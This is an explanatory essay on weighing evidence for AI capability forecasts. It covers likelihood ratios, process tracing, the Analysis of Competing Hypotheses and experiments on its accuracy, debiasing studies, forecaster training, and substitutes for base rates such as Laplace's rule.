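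Doubts about a source also belong in the likelihoods. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as the fact that a particular source made a claim, not as the truth of the claim. For example, Anthropic's staff survey put coding uplift at 4x. A forecaster would ask how likely the staff of a company that sells coding AI would be to report 4x if the true figure were 4x, and if it were 2x. If the answers were 0.6 and 0.3, the survey would favour 4x over 2x by only 2 to 1. A source that would make the same claim whatever the truth has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its claim should not change the forecast.

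### Four kinds of test

Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain a single event, such as a country's tax reform. In a method called process tracing, they look for clues to how the event came about and consider what finding or not finding each clue would mean. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms the hypothesis, but failing weakens it only somewhat. Passing a doubly decisive test confirms the hypothesis, and failing eliminates it. A straw-in-the-wind test changes the hypothesis's probability only slightly, whatever the result.

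Each test is a pattern of two likelihoods. The table gives invented values and shows what happens to a hypothesis that starts at 50%.

| Test | Chance of the clue if true | Chance of the clue if false | Probability if the clue is found | Probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |
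| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

Suppose the hypothesis is that a leading company already has an Automated Coder. A fall in its job adverts for engineers would be a straw in the wind, because companies hire less for many reasons. Testing whether the company's AI can do routine programming unaided would be a hoop test, because an Automated Coder almost certainly could, but so could many weaker systems. Dismissing most of its engineers without slowing down would be a smoking gun, but a company with an Automated Coder might never do this, so finding that it hasn't would mean little. A trial in which some teams gave up their engineers and others gave up their coding AI could be doubly decisive.

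Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends using them with newer methods that treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories, because the likelihoods already contain everything the names convey. They also think the names can make evidence sound stronger than it is. In one published example of a smoking gun, the clue had a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false, a ratio of only 4.

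They prefer to measure evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The so-called smoking gun comes to 6 decibels. They suggest about 30 for decisive evidence, which is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the benchmark case, all three findings together favour more computation over general skill by 7.5 decibels, which is noticeable but far from decisive. Decibels from separate findings can be added, so many weak clues can amount to strong evidence, but only if each finding brings new information.

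### Counting the same finding twice

Suppose the benchmark forecaster reads a second article saying that computation per task tripled, and both articles rely on the same company announcement. If the forecaster applies the same likelihoods again, the probability of general skill falls from 22% to 11% and that of more computation rises from 74% to 87%, even though the second article adds no new evidence.

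How much a second finding should count depends on how probable it is under each explanation, given that the first has already appeared. Once the company has made its announcement, a second article about it is likely whichever explanation is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the article should hardly change the probability of each explanation. The worked example avoided this complication by assuming that the three findings were independent of one another under each explanation.

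Dependence between findings can be hard to spot because neither has to cause the other. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper printed in May. The interview can't have influenced the newspaper, but the informant may have read the article. Using independent sources is good advice but not a complete solution, because whether the two accounts corroborate each other depends on the hypothesis. The order in which the researcher considers the findings shouldn't matter, so they can check for mistakes by changing the order and seeing whether the answer changes.

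ACH has no step for handling dependent evidence, and its users seem to need one. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, mention an experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. Forecasters can guard against this by recording each finding's original source and combining findings that share a source into a single row.

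### When silence is evidence

People notice reports more easily than the lack of them, so Heuer tells analysts to ask what evidence they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and to record any that is missing. For example, when an enemy might be about to attack, the preparations it has not made can be more informative than the ones it has.

How much a lack of contrary evidence counts depends on how likely someone was to find it if it existed. Suppose an auditor searches the benchmark model's training data for test questions. The search has an 80% chance of finding a leak if there was one, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there wasn't. A clean result is then 20% likely after a leak and 95% likely otherwise, a ratio of about 0.21. On its own, that result would lower the probability of a leak from 20% to 5%. If nobody had searched, there might be a 2% chance of hearing about a real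 leak and a 1% chance of hearing a false rumour. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability only from 20% to 19.8%.

People can also give too much weight to an absence of evidence. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, US intelligence had reported "no indication" that India would test in the near term. Heuer argued that the agencies had confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. If India was hiding its preparations for a test, analysts could expect to see few signs of them. He advised analysts who are tempted to write that there is no evidence for a hypothesis to ask whether they would see evidence if it were true. The same question is useful for AI forecasts, because AI companies don't publish everything about their unreleased models.

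### Which assumption failed?

A prediction usually rests on several assumptions. If it fails, at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a survey will show a coding uplift of 3x by next June. The prediction depends on two assumptions: that uplift is growing at the expected rate, which the forecaster thinks is 90% likely, and that the survey measures uplift accurately, which they think is 60% likely. The survey shows 2x. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the two assumptions are independent and that the prediction would have succeeded only if both were true.

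Before the result, there was a 54% chance that the growth assumption was true and the survey was accurate, a 36% chance that only the growth assumption was true, a 6% chance that only the survey was accurate, and a 4% chance that both were wrong. The result rules out the first case, leaving 46 percentage points. The growth assumption is true in 36 of those, so its probability falls from 90% to 78%. The survey is accurate in only 6, so its probability falls from 60% to 13%. The survey's probability falls more because the forecaster trusted it less to begin with.

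That arithmetic is reasonable, but it also lets people protect a favourite assumption by blaming whatever is weakest. According to Uneasy Money's *Dr. Popper* (2019), the philosopher Karl Popper accepted that a prediction can fail because of an auxiliary assumption or a measurement error. His rule was that scientists should not save a theory by adding convenient assumptions after the fact, but should accept the failure and look for a better theory.

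Forecasters can follow a milder version of this rule by writing down their auxiliary assumptions, with probabilities, before the result arrives. If they later blame one of these assumptions for a failed prediction, they should test it separately. Suppose a second, more reliable study also finds 2x, a result with a 10% chance if growth is on course and a 90% chance if it isn't. The probability that growth is on course then drops from 78% to 29%. The first result lowered it only slightly, but the survey's inaccuracy can't explain the second.

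### From the assumption to the milestone

After revising the probability of an assumption, the forecaster updates the forecast by estimating the chance of the milestone under each explanation, multiplying each chance by the probability of that explanation, and adding the results. In the benchmark case, suppose the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 is 60% if the jump reflects general skill, 20% if it came from leaked questions, and 40% if it came from more computation. The forecast then falls from 46% with the priors to 44% with the posteriors.

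The assumption's probability has more than halved, but the forecast has barely moved, because most of the lost probability went to the rival explanation of more computation, which also leads to the milestone fairly often. A forecaster who had lumped the two rivals together as "not general skill", and given that a 20% chance of leading to the milestone, would have lowered the forecast from 40% to 29%.

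When there are only two possibilities, the gap between the forecast if the assumption is true and the forecast if it is false measures how much the forecast depends on the assumption. Multiplying that gap by the change in the assumption's probability gives the change in the forecast. Here that is 0.4 multiplied by 28 percentage points, or about 11 points. This shortcut works only if the finding has no other effect on the milestone. Tripled computation could also make an Automated Coder too expensive to run, for instance, and the forecaster would have to allow for that separately.

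Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's assumptions gives the right probability for the milestone only if the assumptions are independent and the milestone needs every one of them. Ten assumptions that are each 80% likely give a product of about 11%, which makes the milestone seem improbable whether or not those conditions hold.

Assumptions about AI are often correlated. Continued investment, a growing supply of chips and steady improvements in algorithms may all depend on whether AI remains profitable. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI remains profitable, and that each of the ten assumptions is 98% likely if it does and 26% likely if it doesn't. Each is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now 61%.

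Correlation can also make assumptions less likely to be true together than the product of their separate probabilities suggests. This applies to "progress is rapid" and "there is no pause" if rapid progress makes a government pause more likely. The correct calculation uses the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones on the list are true. Ten assumptions require nine of these conditional judgements, and most people would find the later ones very hard to make.

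The product is also the probability of only one route to the milestone, and there may be others. Five independent steps at 80% each give a 33% chance that the route works. If there is a 40% chance of reaching the milestone another way when that route fails, the total chance of reaching it is 60%. Adding details to a scenario makes thescenario less probable without making the milestone less probable, so it would be a mistake to treat the low probability of the full story in AI 2027 as the probability of the AI it describes.

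A long list of assumptions can still limit a forecast, because a milestone can't be more probable than any assumption it requires. If one necessary assumption has a 30% chance of being true, the milestone has at most a 30% chance, however the other assumptions are related. So before multiplying probabilities, a forecaster should check which assumptions are necessary for the milestone and which apply only to the most familiar route to it.

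### Criticisms of ACH

Several critics argue that ACH rests on a confused theory of evidence. Mandel and colleagues object that ACH leaves "consistent" undefined. An analyst could take the word to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two match. These three can differ greatly. They also object that ACH gives no weight to positive support and does nothing to make analysts consider priors or base rates.

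*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) gives an example of the danger of giving one finding too much weight. Inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country, and analysts conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas could easily be there without an enrichment programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of such countries have a programme, and that inspectors would detect krypton in 90% of those and in 50% of the rest. The probability of a programme after the detection is then only about 9%.

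Defenders can answer much of this from Heuer's own text. He suggested, as an option, that analysts fill each cell with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. That number is a likelihood, so an analyst who also assigns priors can apply Bayes' rule. Pope and Jøsang, who proposed a version of ACH with base rates, described it as consistent with Heuer's intent. Heuer also told analysts not to let the matrix dictate their conclusion. But his basic instructions never mention priors, and an analyst who follows only those instructions will count minuses.

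*Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, raises a different objection, that ACH misuses Popper's idea of falsification. Popper held that an observation could refute a theory by logically contradicting it, but that no number of failed refutations could make a theory probable. ACH users, however, treat the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as probably true. Niemoczynski considers this an argument from ignorance, since there may be evidence against that hypothesis that nobody has looked for or that someone has hidden.

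He is right that ACH isn't falsification in Popper's sense. Randolph Pherson, who helped develop the later versions, claimed that it was, and that one or a few compelling inconsistent items were enough to discard a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues also reject the comparison, because Popper was concerned with universal claims. One black swan disproves "all swans are white", but no single finding is likely to disprove that a particular country is building a bomb. Heuer said only that trying to disprove hypotheses was a useful principle, and that analysts could not fully apply the scientific method to intuitive judgements.

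ACH can also be justified without Popper. If a list of hypotheses is complete and only one can be true, their probabilities add up to 100%, so evidence that lowers some must raise others. This inference depends on the list being complete, so a missing hypothesis is a serious problem. Anyone who simply counts minuses does risk arguing from ignorance, but Heuer warned against the same mistake, using the same Indian nuclear tests as his example.

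Niemoczynski also objects that ACH makes analysts mark ambiguous evidence as simply for or against a hypothesis. He proposes a matrix in which they rate how well each hypothesis explains each item, from 1 to 5, and add up the ratings. In his example, analysts have six items of evidence about whether India is testing nuclear weapons, including ambiguous seismic signals, building work at known test sites and the absence of detectable radioactive isotopes. Concealed testing scores 20, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. He says ACH would instead favor natural seismic activity, because it has two items against it and the other hypotheses have three each.

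His ratings are finer than pluses and minuses, but the method has faults of its own. The hypothesis of natural seismic activity implies that India is not testing, so it can't be more probable than "no testing", yet it scores higher. Three of the six items concern seismic events in the same region, so adding their ratings could easily count one fact several times. The method also uses no priors. The example doesn't show whether the answer came from a better logic of explanation or from the analysts' existing suspicion that India was concealing something.

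None of these arguments can establish whether ACH improves forecasts in practice, and experiments have mostly found little benefit. Bayes' rule has a practical weakness too, because putting numbers on such complex evidence involves what Fairfield and Charman admit is "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They still find the numbers useful when people disagree, because each person can point to the likelihood they would change. In the benchmark case, two forecasters who disagreed about general skill might discover that one had put the chance of tripled computation at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. They could then look up how much computation earlier models used when their general skill improved.

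## Does looking for contrary evidence make forecasts more accurate?

Thinking of reasons why they might be wrong usually makes people less overconfident, but there is much less evidence that it makes their forecasts more accurate. Experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the CIA method that ranks hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them, have mostly found no gain in accuracy. The best results for real forecasts come from a short training course that taught several skills together, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from looking for contrary evidence. None of these experiments tested an evidence record, so its effect on AI forecasts has to be inferred.

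The experiments are easy to misread because researchers measured different things. Some measured bias, such as giving more weight to evidence for a hypothesis one already prefers. Others measured coherence, which is whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives later is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 120%. Researchers also measured accuracy, which is how close the probabilities come to the truth, and breadth, which is how many possible outcomes people consider. These don't always improve together. For example, someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would be coherent, but their forecasts would be almost useless.

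### Early experiments on ACH

In 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, published an experiment with analysts at the US military's regional intelligence centres. He gave them two problems, each with fewer than 20 pieces of evidence. Artner and colleagues report that analysts who used a structured method for testing hypotheses were much more accurate on one problem, but that the method had little effect on the other. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker concluded that intelligence analysis has a neglected scientific side and would benefit from more structure. One success in two attempts is weak support for adding structure, because the method may have suited only one of the problems.

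*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Folker's was the only earlier experiment on how well ACH works. The researchers asked 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to investigate the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had suggested three causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too fast or too far, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device.

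Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three causes. Twelve filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the other 12 rated the evidence only at the end. Confirmation bias would appear as a positive correlation between people's confidence in a cause and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. For unbiased readers, the correlation should be around zero.

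| Correlation between confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| People with no experience as analysts | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The correlation was about three-quarters lower with ACH among people who had never been analysts, but ACH made no significant difference among the experienced analysts, the people Heuer designed it for.

Even the benefit for beginners is uncertain. The evidence for it comes from comparing seven people with five, and the significance test treated each person's nine observations as independent. The two groups also rated the evidence at different times. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that the delay had affected the ratings, but they could check this only among the experienced analysts.

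Participants mistook evidence against a cause for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. But they gave supporting evidence more weight when they already believed in the cause, for example by scoring it 2 where they might otherwise have scored it 1. Someone keeping an evidence record could likewise put every finding in the right column but underrate the contrary ones. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the Iowa explosion, so we don't know whether ACH led anyone closer to the truth.

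### ACH and accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires a question with a known answer, so Mandel and colleagues made one up. They told 50 British intelligence analysts about a region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its people. The analysts had to judge a detainee's tribe from 12 clues, such as whether the detainee had a job. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so they could apply Bayes' rule. If the clues are independent within each tribe, the detainee has a 46% chance of belonging to the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the largest.

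Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just finished a course in ACH and had to use it. The others took the course afterwards and could work however they liked.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
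| Correlation between the rated and true usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Both groups did badly, with average errors not much smaller than the 0.33 expected from numbers picked at random. The analysts without ACH were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect of ACH could plausibly be anything from a 0.02 reduction in error to a 0.11 increase. That makes a large benefit unlikely on this task, but it doesn't prove that ACH does harm. With 25 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

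ACH helped analysts recognise which clues were useful, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. Analysts without ACH who were better at judging the clues also gave more accurate probabilities, but the two skills were almost unrelated among those who used ACH.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH users go wrong when they combine the evidence. Suppose three analysts agree that five findings count mildly against hypothesis A and three others count more strongly against hypothesis B. Each analyst scores the five mild findings −1, so A totals −5. The first scores all three stronger findings −2, which gives B −6, and prefers A. The second uses −2 only twice, gets −5 for B and calls it a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, gets −3 for B and prefers B. They reach different conclusions because ACH has no rule for how strong a finding must be to score −2. An evidence record might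 therefore help forecasters notice the most useful findings, but they would still need a sound way to combine them.

Correcting the analysts' arithmetic helped far more than ACH did. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was about 165%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the first three analysts.

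Some of that improvement would have happened even if the analysts had known nothing. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averaging evens out extreme values. However, it also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers, so their answers must have contained some real information that individual errors had obscured. AI forecasters who give separate probabilities for a milestone arriving in 2027, in 2028 and later can easily make the same correction by checking that the total is 100%.

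Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the written work from the same experiment and found that 80% of the analysts without ACH had drawn up a matrix of their own. Most of those using ACH ignored its rule that only evidence against a hypothesis should count. The ACH group was also less likely to use the base rates, which were the sizes of the tribes. So the experiment compared a course in ACH with analysts' existing habits, and it can't show how people with no method would do.

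Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) in which people playing the part of analysts gave probabilities before and after using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards and no more accurate than a control group's. When the researchers averaged several people's answers, the averages from before ACH were more accurate than those from after. This advantage grew as they included more people in the average, so ACH might be especially unhelpful to a team that combines its members' forecasts.

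### Evidence of uncertain quality

Because a defender of ACH could object that intelligence analysts hardly ever receive exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence in each case was a background check and two informants' claims, with descriptions such as "likely" and "fairly reliable". Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability they thought each description implied, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers.

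Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks that a weak informant is right 55% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist. The weak informant agrees, but the strong informant says the suspect is a gang member. By Bayes' rule, this person should put the chance that the suspect is a gang member at 84%.

This design measures coherence but not accuracy, since the suspects were imaginary and had no true identity. ACH didn't improve coherence on any of the tests. With or without it, people gave the two hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They were also much too cautious. By Bayes' rule, their own readings of the evidence should have moved them an average of 33 percentage points away from 50%, but after correction for the totals, they moved only 13. A forecaster with this habit could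 keep a careful record of contrary evidence and still change the forecast too little.

Some pairs of cases were identical except that the labels "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped. People using ACH were slightly less consistent within these pairs, with an average difference of 22 percentage points compared with 18 for the others, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. They also gave weight to worthless evidence, since an informant they considered as likely to be wrong as right still had about a third as much influence on their matrix as a perfectly reliable one. Calculating a likelihood ratio would prevent this mistake, because the ratio for such an informant is 1.

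ACH did no better at reducing bias in a more realistic setting. An experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite used a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. The version of ACH taught to British analysts had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people's judgements. But the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a modest benefit remains possible.

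The layout of the matrix may matter too. When 161 staff and students at a British university compared pairs of hypotheses, more than half appeared to rely only on supporting evidence. They did this least when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's layout, which let them read everything about one hypothesis in a single line. The layout did not affect whether they considered how credible the evidence was.

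Analysts may also be less biased than the inventors of these methods feared. Of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets who did similar tasks without ACH training, two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides. Nearly all of them changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted contrary evidence alone did so, though there were just nine of them. This is a reason to include a column for supporting evidence even in a record kept mainly to find weaknesses.

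Researchers usually give participants all the evidence, so these experiments can't show whether ACH makes people search better. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) let 191 law students choose what to find out about a suspect. Both the students who had learned ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. Reading about bias may have been enough to make the students search in a balanced way, or they may have done so without any help.

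*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although some parts of it might be useful. It advises intelligence agencies against requiring analysts to learn or use ACH. Mandel co-wrote the review and several of the experiments, so the review isn't entirely independent, but experiments by other researchers haven't shown a reliable benefit either.

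### Asking why one might be wrong

Psychologists have had more success with simpler instructions. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely they were to be right. People tend to be overconfident on such questions, but when participants first had to list reasons for and against each answer, their confidence came closer to their success rate.

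The researchers then tried a shorter version, in which people chose an answer and wrote down a single reason. Writing a reason against the answer reduced overconfidence. Writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of supporting reasons when they chose the answer.

Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved here. Someone who is right 70% of the time but claims to be 85% sure will have more accurate probabilities after lowering their confidence to 75%, even if they learn nothing new about the subject. In a milestone forecast, the equivalent would probably be a wider range of dates. Thinking of reasons to doubt the forecast wouldn't necessarily move the median, because some might point to an earlier date and others to a later one.

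In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave strong supporters and opponents of the death penalty two pieces of research, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. People given such mixed evidence tend to find fault with the research that contradicts their view and end up more convinced of that view. Telling participants to be as objective as possible didn't help, but it did help to tell them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same research the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

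AI forecasters could easily apply this test to measurements of coding uplift. Someone who accepts the Anthropic staff survey's figure of 4x can ask whether they would trust a survey of the same staff that found 1.2x. A sceptic who cites METR's low figure can ask whether they would overlook the study's problems recruiting participants if the figure had been high. However, Lord and colleagues measured bias and could not check anyone's accuracy, because there was no agreed answer about the death penalty.

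Explaining how something might happen tends to make it seem more likely. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) looked for ways to prevent this by asking some people to explain one possible outcome of an event and others to explain two. Explaining two outcomes reduced the effect even when they weren't opposites, apparently because it prompted people to think of further possibilities. It worked only if people found the alternative plausible. This gives some support to recording alternative evidence as well as contrary evidence. It also suggests that adding an implausible alternative just to fill an empty cell would be of little use.

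Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, told people how a historical conflict had ended and asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. People who had to list ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. They had trouble thinking of ten, and seem to have taken this as a sign that the alternatives were weak. The experiment tested hindsight, and the effect might be different for forecasts, but it would still be unwise to require ten contrary findings for every assumption. A forecaster who finds only two good ones can record those, along with where they searched, and stop.

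### Scenarios and assigned dissent

Considering more possibilities can also make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which scenario exercises made experts' predictions less accurate. As the experts imagined different futures for Canada and Japan in some detail, each future came to seem more likely, until the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. Experts with a flexible style of thinking, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, perhaps because they could more easily imagine things turning out differently.

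The same thing could easily happen with an AI milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2029, then imagines three ways it could happen. If each seems 25% likely and only one can happen, the total is now 75%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they may have to deal with, not to make predictions. That is a fair answer when nobody attaches probabilities to the scenarios. When forecasters do attach them, they can avoid Tetlock's problem by making sure the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%.

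In a pilot study for RAND, Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 documents that US intelligence agencies had produced in 2013 and 2014. Roughly a quarter clearly used structured techniques, and these generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which often assumed that current trends would continue. This is partly true by definition, because many of the documents that used the techniques presented alternative scenarios. The researchers judged the documents' quality themselves and didn't check whether the predictions came true. The techniques also weren't assigned at random, so analysts may have used them mainly on subjects where the outcome was obviously uncertain.

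One of the CIA papers was very similar to an evidence record. It identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement and examined the evidence for and against each. It also covered gaps in the information, what would follow if an assumption was wrong, and whether there were signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave the analysts' confidence in each assumption and any dissenting views. Artner and colleagues considered the paper effective analysis, though they thought it would frustrate a senior reader who wanted a single prediction. They also thought a similar check would have improved a National Intelligence Council memo that depended on a questionable assumption. These opinions of experienced reviewers are the closest this research comes to evaluating the practice of recording the evidence for each assumption.

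Another way to find contrary evidence is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group's view. Artner and colleagues cite research finding that this doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their original view. One possible reason is that people feel they have dealt with the objections once they have listened to them.

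Sincere disagreement seems to work better than role-played disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups containing someone who really disagreed with groups in which a member only played the part. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking, even when the role-players made similar arguments. The researchers measured the ideas people produced, not forecast accuracy.

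Some forecasting teams already have members who sincerely disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, gave very different dates for the Automated Coder in the same update. Each could write up the evidence against the assumptions behind the other's date. That would probably produce stronger objections than asking a colleague who agreed with both of them to pretend to disagree.

### Training forecasters

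The strongest evidence about real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The team recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast political and economic events, trained some of them, chosen at random, and compared everyone's forecasts with what happened.

The training took less than an hour. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event an 80% chance, their score for that forecast is 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

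Reducing overconfidence alone can produce a gain of about this size. The person who is right 70% of the time but claims to be 85% sure has an average Brier score of 0.2325. Lowering their confidence to 75% improves the score by about 9%, to 0.2125. But the volunteers' gains didn't come only from adjusting their confidence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that training also made forecasters better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Working in teams helped as well.

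The course taught people to use base rates, average several estimates, consider other points of view, revise their forecasts and learn from past mistakes. Because the researchers compared the whole course with no course, they couldn't tell how much each lesson contributed. Much of the improvement may have come from using base rates. If so, the course would help AI forecasters less, because they have few base rates to work with. The tournament questions also had clear answers that usually arrived within months, so forecasters could find out fairly quickly whether their methods were working.

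### Applying the results to evidence records

Most of the other experiments resemble AI forecasting even less. The tasks were short, and the researchers knew the answers to many of them in advance. The Iowa exercise took participants two hours at most, whereas a forecaster may keep a record for years. Cheikes and colleagues point out that real problems can involve hundreds or thousands of pieces of evidence, many less reliable than those in their experiment.

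It isn't clear which way these differences would change the results. A written record might be more useful over several years than over two hours, because people forget why they believed something. But Mandel and colleagues doubt that difficult conditions would favour ACH in particular. They see no compelling reason why the method should help with vague evidence if it doesn't help when all the evidence is clear and precise.

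The effect may also depend on who uses the method. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH could harm the best analysts most, by shifting their attention from the problem to the procedure, while perhaps helping the weakest. The Iowa experiment fits this idea, since only beginners appeared to benefit, but its groups were too small to confirm it. If they are right, experienced AI forecasters would gain less from a detailed form than newcomers would.

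The parts of an evidence record have very unequal support. Koriat and colleagues found that writing down a reason against one's answer improved calibration, and Hirt and Markman found that explaining an alternative reduced bias. None of these experiments tested signposts, review dates or replacement forecasts, whose use rests on the experience of planners and analysts. They also didn't test whether recording contrary evidence separately for each assumption improves a forecast.

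Researchers could test this directly without waiting for an AI milestone. They could ask forecasters about results due within a few months, such as the next time horizon METR measures or the score of the next leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A randomly chosen half of the forecasters would keep an evidence record for each assumption, and the other half would spend the same amount of time on the questions in their own way. The researchers would then compare the two groups' Brier scores. They would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and nearly 400 in each for a small one.

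## What can stand in for base rates when a milestone has never been reached?

Forecasters can replace a missing base rate with a rule based on how long people have tried and failed, with the history of comparable technologies, or with a trend in something they can measure. None of these can date a milestone precisely. Looking for a base rate for each assumption usually works better, because many assumptions turn out right or wrong years before the milestone arrives.

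### Why AI milestones have thin base rates

The course that made tournament forecasters more accurate taught them to use base rates, but AI forecasters have very few past cases to count. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that matches humans at most economically valuable work, has ever come due, so nobody can say who is good at making them. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they wrote in, though the data set is small.

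Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is worded. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same definition can shift the answer by a similar amount, 10 to 15 years.

AI tests don't stay useful long enough to stand in for base rates. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while human experts scored around 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, so close together that the exam was of little use for comparing them. Some scores may also have been inflated. When researchers hid one answer option, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests it might have seen the questions in training.

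Sarma and colleagues found that small teams or individuals build most of the forecasting models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the models' results or find errors in their code.

### Laplace's rule

The simplest substitute for a base rate uses only the number of failures so far. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knew nothing about the sun except that it had risen every day, and asked how confident that person should be about tomorrow. For AI, his rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, but that we don't know what it is and initially consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n years without success:

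chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

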